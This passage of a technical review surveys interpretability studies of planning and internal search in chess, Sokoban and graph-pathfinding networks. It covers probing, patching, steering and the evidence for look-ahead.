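The selection of puzzles limits all of these conclusions. The filter favoured puzzles in which the first two moves share a target square. When Jenner and colleagues separately analysed the 17% of puzzles in which those moves have different target squares, nearly all the effects were weaker. In those puzzles, setting L12H12's other 4,095 weights to zero did more harm than removing the one connection from the third move to the first. The head may be specialised for sacrifices. In the comments on the group's post, Jenner also wrote that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions.

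Lookup is the weakest of the five hypotheses because it cannot explain heads that perform the same function on different squares and at different distances. Heuristics on the present state may well explain most ordinary moves, but in the selected puzzles they do not explain why an empty square that the rook will reach on White's next turn matters more than 61 other squares.

The network may still be recognising multi-move patterns, since that would also require information about h4. Patching, ablation and probing test whether information about a future move is present or needed, but not whether the network obtained it by following the moves or by recognising a familiar combination. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot settle this. The strong dependence on the type of puzzle looks more like a collection of specialised tricks than a general procedure.

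Look-ahead along one line still seems the better explanation of how the network handles forcing sacrifices. The piece heads and L12H12 work across many combinations, and a network that stored each combination separately would have no obvious need for shared components. Branching search is also possible, but the evidence for it is weaker, because neither Cruz nor Lin and colleagues showed that the network evaluates two lines and chooses between them by comparing the results.

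### Skill and deeper layers

Litman (September 2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that a chess network makes more use of its deeper layers when it plays at a higher level, which might seem to strengthen the case for look-ahead. The network, Maia-3, imitates human players. It has eight layers and takes an Elo rating as part of its input, so an experimenter can raise its skill without changing any parameters.

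Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

depth = Σ l · m_l / Σ m_l

where m_l is the total change from removing the heads of layer l one at a time. Suppose layer 2 contributes 6 and layer 5 contributes 4. The depth is (2 × 6 + 5 × 4) / 10 = 3.2. If layer 5's contribution doubles, the depth rises to 52 / 14, or about 3.7, even though layer 2 does as much as before.

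Something similar happened in Maia-3. Litman first studied forks that attack the king and queen together. From the lowest rating to the highest, the depth increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the forking piece, and it increased most for knights. The effect of one head in layer 2 stayed roughly constant. On knight forks, the effects of two deeper heads grew to four to eight times their original size, and at the top rating they made up 30% of the total effect.

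But a deeper layer is a later stage of processing and need not represent a later move. The depth also increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for quiet moves that create no threat and for blunders that give away a piece. Litman then measured how much more the depth increased for a puzzle's solution than for the best other move in the same position. If this extra increase reflected look-ahead, it should be larger for longer mates. It was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, and these differences are within the margin of error. The largest extra increase, 0.51 layers, was for knight forks, which a network could recognise from the position of three pieces.

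Litman notes that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players and that the shift in Maia-3 is in the same direction, though the resemblance is loose. The study barely changes the case for look-ahead in Leela's network. For sacrifices, which make up much of Jenner and colleagues' evidence, the extra increase was 0.01 layers, indistinguishable from zero.

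## Reading a planning procedure from a network's weights

The chess experiments did not show how Leela's network arrives at the future moves it represents. In Sokoban, researchers can read part of the planning procedure from the network's weights, the parameters that connect one activation to another. They can do this because the Sokoban network is about a hundredth the size of Leela's and the puzzle has simple rules.

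### Pushes that cannot be undone

The levels in these studies are 10 × 10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, and a box in a corner can't be moved again. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a corridor with a box right beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the entrance earns an immediate reward, but it also seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The player has to notice this before the first push because it can't repair the damage afterwards.

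Guez and colleagues trained their network with a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for each box on a target, and a small penalty for every step. Nothing in the program predicted the next position or tried out moves. The network has three layers with a memory, and it runs all three in sequence three times before each action, with each run called a tick. So an action gets nine layers of computation in sequence, plus whatever the memory holds from earlier steps.

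Each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. It updates them by applying the same kernels, which are small tables of weights, at every square. A 3 × 3 kernel computes a square's new number from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, so detailed information about a route can travel only one square per update.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, while a large network without memory solved 96%. On the hardest levels, a nine-layer version of the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. An explicit tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

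### Finding a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and looked for plans inside it. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For most squares the correct answer was "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square and could only compute weighted sums of them, so it could not work out a route itself.

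They scored the probes by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses, and gave each of the five possible answers equal weight. In the second layer, the box probe scored about 0.93 out of 1. A probe given the raw board instead, including the eight neighbouring squares, scored about 0.52. This control is rather weak, because the network's activations at one square can carry information from the whole board. A probe on an untrained network, as in the chess study by Jenner and colleagues, would have been a stricter control.

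When Bush and colleagues drew the box probe's predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box down into a corridor along the shortest path. The agent could not have got past the box to push it further, and within a few ticks the arrows switched to a longer route. In another level, two boxes had paths to the same target until one path switched to a free target.

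The plans also responded to changes during play. When the researchers put a wall across a planned route, the decoded plan went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of their five examples. They designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the network revises a plan. But they also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 ordinary levels, and found that the decoded plans predicted its later actions steadily better during the wait.

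In the third step, Bush and colleagues tried to change the network's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

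| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls used sets of random weights of a similar size. Their success varied widely between sets, so some sets must have disrupted the short route as well. The gap is still large in most rows, and smallest for boxes in the first layer.

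Bush and colleagues also tested the network on 200 levels with a corridor like the one described above. It solves none of them if it has to act immediately. They inserted one future move into its plan, the agent's step onto the corridor entrance. The network then often pushed the nearby box out of the way and solved the level, especially when they inserted the move in the second layer. Changing a later move had changed an earlier one to fit, as expected if the network looks ahead. The chess studies lacked this kind of substitution test.

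### Channels that store the plan

A probe may combine the signals a network uses with others that merely accompany them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a network with the same design without using probes, and found that many store the plan directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box to the right when one is on that square.

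They call these path channels. Of the 59 they identified, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The network's other 37 channels mark objects such as targets, hold the agent's next action, or have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both kinds if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, because a long-term channel can hold the second push until the first is over.

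To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased channels' memory of the previous step, so that the network had to rebuild those channels' contents from the board. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still lowered the rate by 41.3%. These drops seem to be relative to the intact network's score, because the paper also reports a drop of 100% when the network solves nothing. The intact network solves 76.6% of these medium-difficulty levels, so without the memory in its path channels it would solve about a third.

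They also tried to change the agent's next action by editing the channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. It worked in about 99% of cases for the channels that hold the next action, but these come just before the output, so that result is weak evidence about planning.

The 86.3% figure uses a generous criterion from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which counts an intervention as a success if it works for any of the alternative directions. In that study, a box probe scored 82.5% by this criterion but only 49.3% on average over the individual directions. The average was lower partly because the network tended to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck, which is sensible for a planner.

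### One route from box to target

The kernels show how the network fills the path channels. In a simplified version of an example from the 2025 paper, a wall separates one box from one target, with open floor all around. The letters name the squares.

| A (box) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | wall | E |
| F | G | target |

The box can go down and then right, through D, F and G, or right and then down, through B, C and E.

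1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board activate "down" and "right" at A, because a box is there. They also activate "right" at G and "down" at E, because a push from either square would put a box on the target.
2. **Extend.** Forward kernels copy "down" from A to D, where the box would arrive, and "right" from A to B. Backward kernels copy "right" from G to F and "down" from E to C.
3. **Join.** Other kernels connect one direction to another. A push down from D would bring the box to F, so "down" at D and "right" at F strengthen each other. The same happens at the corner of the upper route, and both routes now run all the way from the box to the target.
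4. **Stop.** The target and the walls add negative values to the path channels, which prevent the paths from running on beyond them.
5. **Compete.** At A, "down" and "right" suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. The loser then fades along the rest of its route.
6. **Act.** An agent channel copies "down" to the square above A, where the agent must stand to make the push. Other channels pick out the move for the agent's present square and pass it to the output. After the push, the new view of the board cancels the "down" at A.

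A small difference in strength can settle the competition. Suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and each round subtracts half of each one's strength from the other. After one round they are at 0.35 and 0.20, after two they are at 0.25 and 0.025, and in the third "right" falls below zero. In the real network, the kernels slightly favoured "down", so "down" won even though both routes were equally good.

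Now suppose that C is a wall. The wall puts a negative value on C in the "right" channel. The same kernels that extend paths carry this negative value back to B and then to A, so the upper route disappears without the network needing a separate mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking, in which a search abandons a dead end and returns to an earlier choice.

Several experiments support this account. When the researchers set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active. On a 20 × 20 level where the backward path ran into a wall, they made the negative values at the wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated this change on cases from 512 levels in which a planned push had faded next to a negative square. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term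 ones. They think the second figure is lower because short-term channels also use negative values for the competition between directions.

Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, this pattern emerged within the first 1% of training. The network design and the puzzle therefore seem to favour this solution.

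### Time to extend a path

If paths grow by a few squares at a time, a distant consequence should take longer to affect the agent's choice. Bush and colleagues tested this with corridors of different lengths. In each level, a box at the far end meant that the agent had to avoid blocking the entrance. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no delay with a corridor of 2 squares, one extra step with 6, two with 10 and three with 14. The decoded plans showed the path growing back from the far end, and the agent's first push changed once the path reached the entrance.

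This regular pattern is much better evidence of planning than a general benefit from extra time would be. A network that was only slow to process a new board would have no obvious reason to need one more step for every four squares of corridor.

Extra steps give a modest benefit on ordinary levels. Guez and colleagues reported a gain of about 5% on medium levels from up to ten extra steps. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues mention a gain of 4.7% when the network sees the first observation ten times, but in their detailed results, as in the 2024 study, this gain comes from six extra steps, which raise the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3%. On hard levels the rate rises from 42.8% to 49.7%. The network solves some levels only when it has the extra steps. Without them, it tends to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

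The agent also seems to gain time to plan by walking in circles. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes does this without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. If the agent circles to gain time, it should circle less when given time in another way, and the results roughly matched this prediction. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

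They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks stood still more often, but the total time they spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed. The decoded plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step during cycles, compared with 1.4 at similar moments outside them. Some cycles are probably accidental, but most seem to give the network time to extend its plan. Training could have produced this behavior simply because agents that paused before a risky push solved more levels.

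### Larger boards

A network that had only memorised solutions should do poorly on levels unlike those it trained on. Guez and colleagues trained a network on levels with four boxes and found that it lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, while a smaller version lost 18.5%. When they restricted training to 10,000 levels, the full network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

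Larger boards are a harder test, and they require changing the network because its final stage accepts only boards of 10 × 10 squares, although its kernels can run on a board of any size. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a small probe that chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size. Some of its failures on large boards must therefore come from the replacement or from the style of these levels.

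They also built a simple zigzag level that they could make any size. The network solved it at every size up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however long it was allowed to run. According to the 2025 paper, it failed because the activation weakens as a path gets longer. On a 40 × 40 board, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had never required a stronger signal.

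Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that carry the path channels and other internal activity forward, including the path-extending kernels. This allowed the network to solve a level of 40 × 40 squares, sixteen times the area of its training boards. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, the network solved this level with a factor of 1.2 and got stuck in a loop with a factor of 1.4. The factor of 1.2 also raised the limit for the zigzag level to 25 × 25.

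The result supports the idea that the network learned a reusable procedure. The researchers strengthened weights the network already had, without retraining it or giving it new solutions, and the same operations then connected a box to a target over distances that never occurred in training. A stored pattern for a 10 × 10 board would not help at those distances. The researchers had also used their account of the mechanism to identify the problem, a fading signal, and to find the remedy.

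But the network failed on the 40 × 40 level until people who understood its weights adjusted them, and the evidence at that size comes from variants of one hand-built level. Even with the adjustment, the fading returns on much larger levels, and too high a factor makes the activations chaotic, so the network can no longer abandon a wrong path. A textbook search program would need more time and memory on a larger board, but it wouldn't lose a route because the route was long.

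Some of the reuse also comes from the network's design, which applies each kernel at every square. Once the network has learned to extend a path in one place, it can do so everywhere. The design of Leela's network doesn't guarantee this, and the Sokoban result is little evidence that Leela's network has learned an equally general procedure.

### Whether this is planning

Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The network clearly forms plans. Its channels hold sequences of pushes, some of them dozens of steps ahead, and researchers can watch these sequences grow. The network also acts on its plans, since changing the stored pushes redirects the agent, sometimes for the rest of the level.

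The network meets the second condition less fully. Its extension kernels encode where a box will be after a push, which is part of a model of the game, and the negative values remove paths that run into walls. The network therefore predicts whether a route is possible, but it is less clear whether it predicts how good the route is. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. It completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect first, without measuring their length.

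Internal search requires comparing alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches, partly because they could find no value attached to each plan. The competition they described in 2025 weakens that objection, since two routes can be active at once and the stronger one determines the push. I would call this a limited kind of branching search, in which the network compares routes by how strongly they connect a box to a target.

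 That is enough to choose between two ways around a wall, but it falls short of weighing the full results of two plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that searches. They treat a path's strength as a learned value, though they acknowledge that it leaves out the penalty for each step. Whether this strength counts as an explicitly represented objective is debatable, since a path can be strong simply because it connected early.

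Their account is also much less complete for how the network coordinates several boxes than for how it finds a route for one. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps, and the researchers cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which plan the network follows, even when changing plans makes no sense for solving the level.

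## Checking whether the look-ahead decides the move

In Sokoban, researchers changed the network's stored plan and the agent followed the new one, so the plan had some control over its actions. The evidence for Leela's network is weaker. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that the network solves, where its chosen move always matches the winning line. Their experiments therefore could not reveal a case in which the network represents the winning line but plays a different move.

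In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles that the same network seems to solve in its middle layers and then gets wrong at the end. In a 2026 revision, they tested whether the network used look-ahead in these puzzles and what overrode it.

### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. Sandmann and colleagues obtained them at every layer with a technique called the logit lens. In simplified form, each layer computes

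h_l = normalise( h_(l−1) + u_l )

Here h_l stands for the activations after layer l, u_l is what that layer adds, and "normalise" rescales the result to a standard size. The 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14. To find the preferred move after layer 8, Sandmann and colleagues set u_9 to u_14 to zero, keep the rescaling, and pass the result to the usual policy output. This method needs no extra training. Some other versions train a decoder to predict the final output from earlier layers, which would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

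An early layer might hold the right answer in a form that the policy output can't use, so a bad move read from it is only weak evidence that the answer is missing. But the readings do carry information about good moves, since moves read from deeper layers give stronger play. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating rose from 609 for layer 0 to 1,117 for layer 11. The last three layers raised it to 1,356, 1,670 and then 2,268 for the full network, and accounted for more than two thirds of the total gain.

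The preferred move in a given position changes much less smoothly across layers. In one puzzle that the network solves, a winning knight sacrifice leads at layer 6, a queen check that loses the queen leads at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12 with 51.7%. The knight sacrifice then finishes with 87.5%. In another puzzle, a rook capture has 86.8% at layer 3, but a bishop sacrifice finishes with 92.9%. Late layers can therefore correct an early preference for a capture in favour of a sacrifice.

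They can also do the reverse. In the next example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black losing by more than four pawns.

| Read after layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
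| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 (final) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not at the final one. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and also required the network to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50%. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The extra requirement makes it more likely that the network recognizes the winning line, since it can finish the combination when given the first move.

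### Look-ahead in puzzles the network fails

A correct move can lead at an early layer without any look-ahead. In the example, the queen capture already leads after layer 0, perhaps only because it is a capture. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

Look-ahead counted as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by a larger amount than 95% of the same patches on random squares did. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9% met this standard. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones.

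These results show that the network represents the future move, but not that its early preference for the correct move depends on that representation. To test this, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led at layer 13. They removed the one attention weight in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. The correct move then lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 weights instead. When they also removed the corresponding weight in a second head, which *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* had linked to look-ahead, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

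The information can travel by other routes, so these percentages are minimums. They are good evidence that look-ahead supports the intermediate answer in a large minority of these puzzles. In the others, look-ahead may also support that answer, or the correct move may lead for a simpler reason. In 56% of all forgotten puzzles, the correct move had already lost its lead by layer 13, so the final layer isn't always responsible for the failure.

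### Learned caution

In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the player gives up material at some point in the winning line. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that involves no capture, check or sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general bias toward safe play, which outweighed the result of the look-ahead.

To measure this preference, they used parts of the hand-written scoring function in Stockfish 8, such as its terms for king safety and for threats. For a concept c, a layer's preference is

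preference = Σ p(m) · Δc(m)

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the concept's score. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 0.4 pawns and a quiet move raises it by 0.1. A layer that gives the sacrifice 0.9 and the quiet move 0.1 has a preference of −0.35, and one with the opposite probabilities has a preference of +0.05. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

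This pattern could merely accompany the failures, so the researchers changed the preference directly. The method, called steering, adds the same vector to the activations of all 64 squares:

h′ = h + α · k · v

Here v is the unit vector in the direction that raises the concept preference fastest on average, k is the typical length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. The researchers calculated v from ordinary game positions, not from puzzles. They chose the setting on a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, and the best one reduced the weight on opponent threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. When they applied it to the forgotten puzzles, the network solved 71.7% of them.

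On the general puzzles, steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, and failed 129 that it had solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set and 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer. These percentages imply that only about 280 of the 519 newly solved puzzles were forgotten ones. Steering therefore did more than stop late layers from discarding a solution, and probably made the network play more aggressively in general.

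Alternatively, the vector may simply promote captures and checks, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of Stockfish's concepts distinguishes such moves from others, and found that this predicts part of the concept's effect. Three of the four safety concepts still worked clearly better than predicted. Random vectors did much worse. Steering at layer 2 worked nearly as well as at layer 13, and about three quarters of its benefit to the recovered solutions appeared only in the final layer. This fits their account that steering weakens a late override instead of helping the network find the solution earlier.

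The account is incomplete. Stockfish's terms are human-made proxies that score the position after one move, and they may differ from the network's own measure of safety. The researchers did not identify the attention heads or other components that implement the caution. They found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked, but ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network.

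### Seeing a win after the move but not before

When Sandmann and colleagues used the value output to compare the positions that different moves lead to, it favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the example above, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen capture and 99.8% after it.

These two evaluations are consistent because they are about different positions. After the queen captures on f1, the network receives the new position as input and can use a full forward pass on the few moves that remain. Before the capture, it has to predict and evaluate that position within the same number of layers while also assessing all the other moves, which is harder than recognising a won position given as input.

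The value output also learns to predict the results of games, which depend on the moves the player goes on to choose. For a well-trained network, the value of a position should roughly equal

V(s) = Σ p(m) · V(after m)

In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the win probability after that move is about 75.7%. The correct move therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points to the policy's expected win probability, and all other moves together contribute 10.2. The total is 23.0%, close to the value output's estimate of 21.6%. If the policy always played the correct move, the total would be about 76%.

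This weakens p.b.'s argument that a low win probability suggests the network has not found the mate. The win probability is also low in the forgotten puzzles, although the network shows signs of look-ahead in most of them. A low win probability may therefore mean only that the network is unlikely to play the winning move.

### Whether the training asked for the wrong move

Leela's policy learns to match the results of search, so training might have favoured the cautious move. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings used in training. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most-visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the loss would have pushed the network towards the solution.

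The search finds these moves despite their low priors because its training settings give every move at the root at least one visit in practice. The value output then rates the position after the correct move highly, and the search keeps returning to it. However, the finished network guided these searches, and a weaker version from earlier in training might have produced worse targets.

The error therefore seems to come from what the network learned, not from its objective. Training reduces the average loss over the positions that occur in training, and these puzzles most likely never occurred there. A cautious habit can lower the loss in millions of ordinary positions and still be wrong in a few unusual ones. If this caution is an intuition in the functional sense, then in these puzzles an intuition overrides a correct calculation.

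### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4, the newer Leela network. In the mate-in-one position described earlier, BT4 gives the winning queen capture on h7 a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn on the board and instead deleted a feature that detects it, the probability rose to 90.6%. They concluded that BT4 overestimates White's defensive needs, which they call "defensive fixation". With the pawn in place, the network evaluates White's queen as protected and the position as stable, which favours a more conservative move.

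The deletion clearly affects the decision, but the reason is less certain. Much of the mating move's gain in probability came from the drop in the two captures' scores. Even if the mating move's own score had not changed, that drop would have raised its probability to about 72%. Lin and colleagues also tested individual steps in their explanation and found small effects. Changing a feature linked to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a feature for rook threats to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

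The failure is also rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. This case shows only that defensive considerations can make BT4 miss even an immediate win.

### What caution is worth

Puzzles are a biased test of caution because each has a winning move, which is often a sacrifice. In ordinary games, most moves that give away a queen are mistakes. A network that has learned to rate such moves low will miss some combinations but avoid many blunders, including sacrifices that look good only because its look-ahead missed a defence.

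The last layer is useful overall. The full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than layer 13, which corresponds to scoring roughly 97% in games between them. This difference doesn't measure the value of caution alone, since the last layer does other things as well. To compare the benefits and drawbacks in the full engine, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search with the policy read from either the final layer or layer 13, and kept the value output the same.

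| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles: final layer | Forgotten puzzles: layer 13 | Solved puzzles: final layer | Solved puzzles: layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |

The 0% and 100% in the first row follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. Combining the two sets gives a fairer comparison. With one evaluation (no search), the final layer solves 73% of all these puzzles and layer 13 solves 68%. With eight, layer 13 leads 92% to 88%, because even a short search corrects most of its mistakes. By 800 evaluations, the difference hardly matters. An override that is serious in the network alone can be almost harmless in the complete engine, so an investigator should test the system in the form people will use.

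Language models have a related problem. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that later layers can override correct earlier predictions, and that stopping at an intermediate layer improves accuracy when the model is given misleading text.

### Testing for control

After finding look-ahead in a network, an investigator still has to test how far it controls the output. Log odds alone are a poor measure of this. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, removing the single weight in L12H12 lowers the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. This drop of 1.79 in log odds would count as a large effect in the experiments on solved puzzles, but the network plays the same wrong move either way. The investigator should therefore also record how often an intervention changes the network's move.

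The test positions should include many in which look-ahead and habit favour different moves. If both favour the same move, a correct answer doesn't show which of them decided it. The investigator should also choose the positions without first checking whether the network gets them right, since keeping only its successes would leave out every case in which it followed habit to a wrong move.

A better test than winning sacrifices alone pairs each one with a nearly identical position in which an extra defender, like the bishop in p.b.'s example, refutes the sacrifice. A network strongly biased toward sacrifices would solve all the winning ones, but it should also play the ones that fail. A network strongly biased against sacrifices should decline both. If accurate look-ahead decides the move, the network should play only the sacrifice that works.

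## Applying the tests to graph puzzles and language models

In chess, nobody knows exactly what a network would compute if it looked ahead correctly within one forward pass. Finding a path through a graph is a simpler problem with a known solution. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, connected by one-way links. The task is to name the first step on a route from a start node to a goal node. Researchers can generate as many of these puzzles as they like and remove the shortcuts they can think of. They have much less control over language models, which learn from ordinary text full of regularities nobody has listed.

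The networks in this section are all transformers, so they consist mainly of attention layers, like Leela's network. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each token. In a language model, the tokens are words or parts of words.

### Puzzles without shortcuts

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each puzzle lists a graph's links in random order, then the start and the goal. The depth of a puzzle is roughly the number of steps the network must follow before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. A puzzle whose goal is ten steps away has a depth of only two if every wrong branch ends after two steps, because only the right branch continues past that point.

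Random graphs make poor training puzzles. Their depth is usually one or two, and it almost never exceeds six. Saparov and colleagues therefore built each graph around a chosen depth L:

1. They draw a chain of L links from the start to the goal.
2. They add other chains from the start, each with L or L + 1 links, so that the wrong branches are at least as long as the right one.
3. At this stage the start is the only node with no incoming link, and every other node has exactly one. A network could exploit both facts, so they add a chain that leads into the start and extra nodes with random links.
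4. They shuffle the labels of the nodes, so that a label carries no information about a node's position.

They trained six-layer networks on 883 million puzzles of up to 41 nodes and tested them on new puzzles. The table gives the share of correct answers at several depths.

| Training puzzles | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 12 | Depth 14 | Depth 16 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
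| Designed graphs, depths 1 to 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |
| Designed graphs, depths 1 to 20 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The values in the first row rise again at greater depths because fewer branches fit into the graph. At depth 20, two branches use up all 41 nodes, so a guess is right half the time. The network trained on random graphs had some puzzles of depth five in its training data, but apparently too few to learn from. All three networks had the same design, so the differences come from the training data.

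### Merging paths

To find out how the successful networks work, Saparov and colleagues changed the attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. Finally, they kept only the steps that formed an unbroken chain from the input to the answer.

The result was an algorithm called path merging. For every node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it. Suppose the links run from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. After one layer, the activations for A list B, and those for C list D. In the next layer, the network adds B's list to A's and D's list to C's, so A's list contains B and C, while C's contains D and E. In the third layer, it adds C's list to A's, which then contains all four nodes. The reach can double with every layer, from one step to two and then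 four. A network can also run the procedure backwards, storing the nodes that lead to each node.

Saparov and colleagues detected this algorithm in 92% to 99% of puzzles at each depth for the network trained on all depths. They detected it in at most 5% when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network. This is probably the clearest case of internal search in any of these networks. When it works forwards, the network follows all the branches at once, checks which of them reach the goal, and picks its step accordingly. This search is simpler than AlphaZero's because the network only has to check whether a branch reaches the goal, without judging how promising a position is.

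The learned version is also less efficient than the ideal one. Only about 70% to 85% of the merges combined the largest lists available, because the network had more layers than it needed. This helps explain why the network trained up to depth 12 could solve puzzles at depth 14 but not depth 20. Its merges reached far enough for its training puzzles, and training didn't reward reaching further. Saparov and colleagues add that the network may also use other heuristics alongside the algorithm on some puzzles.

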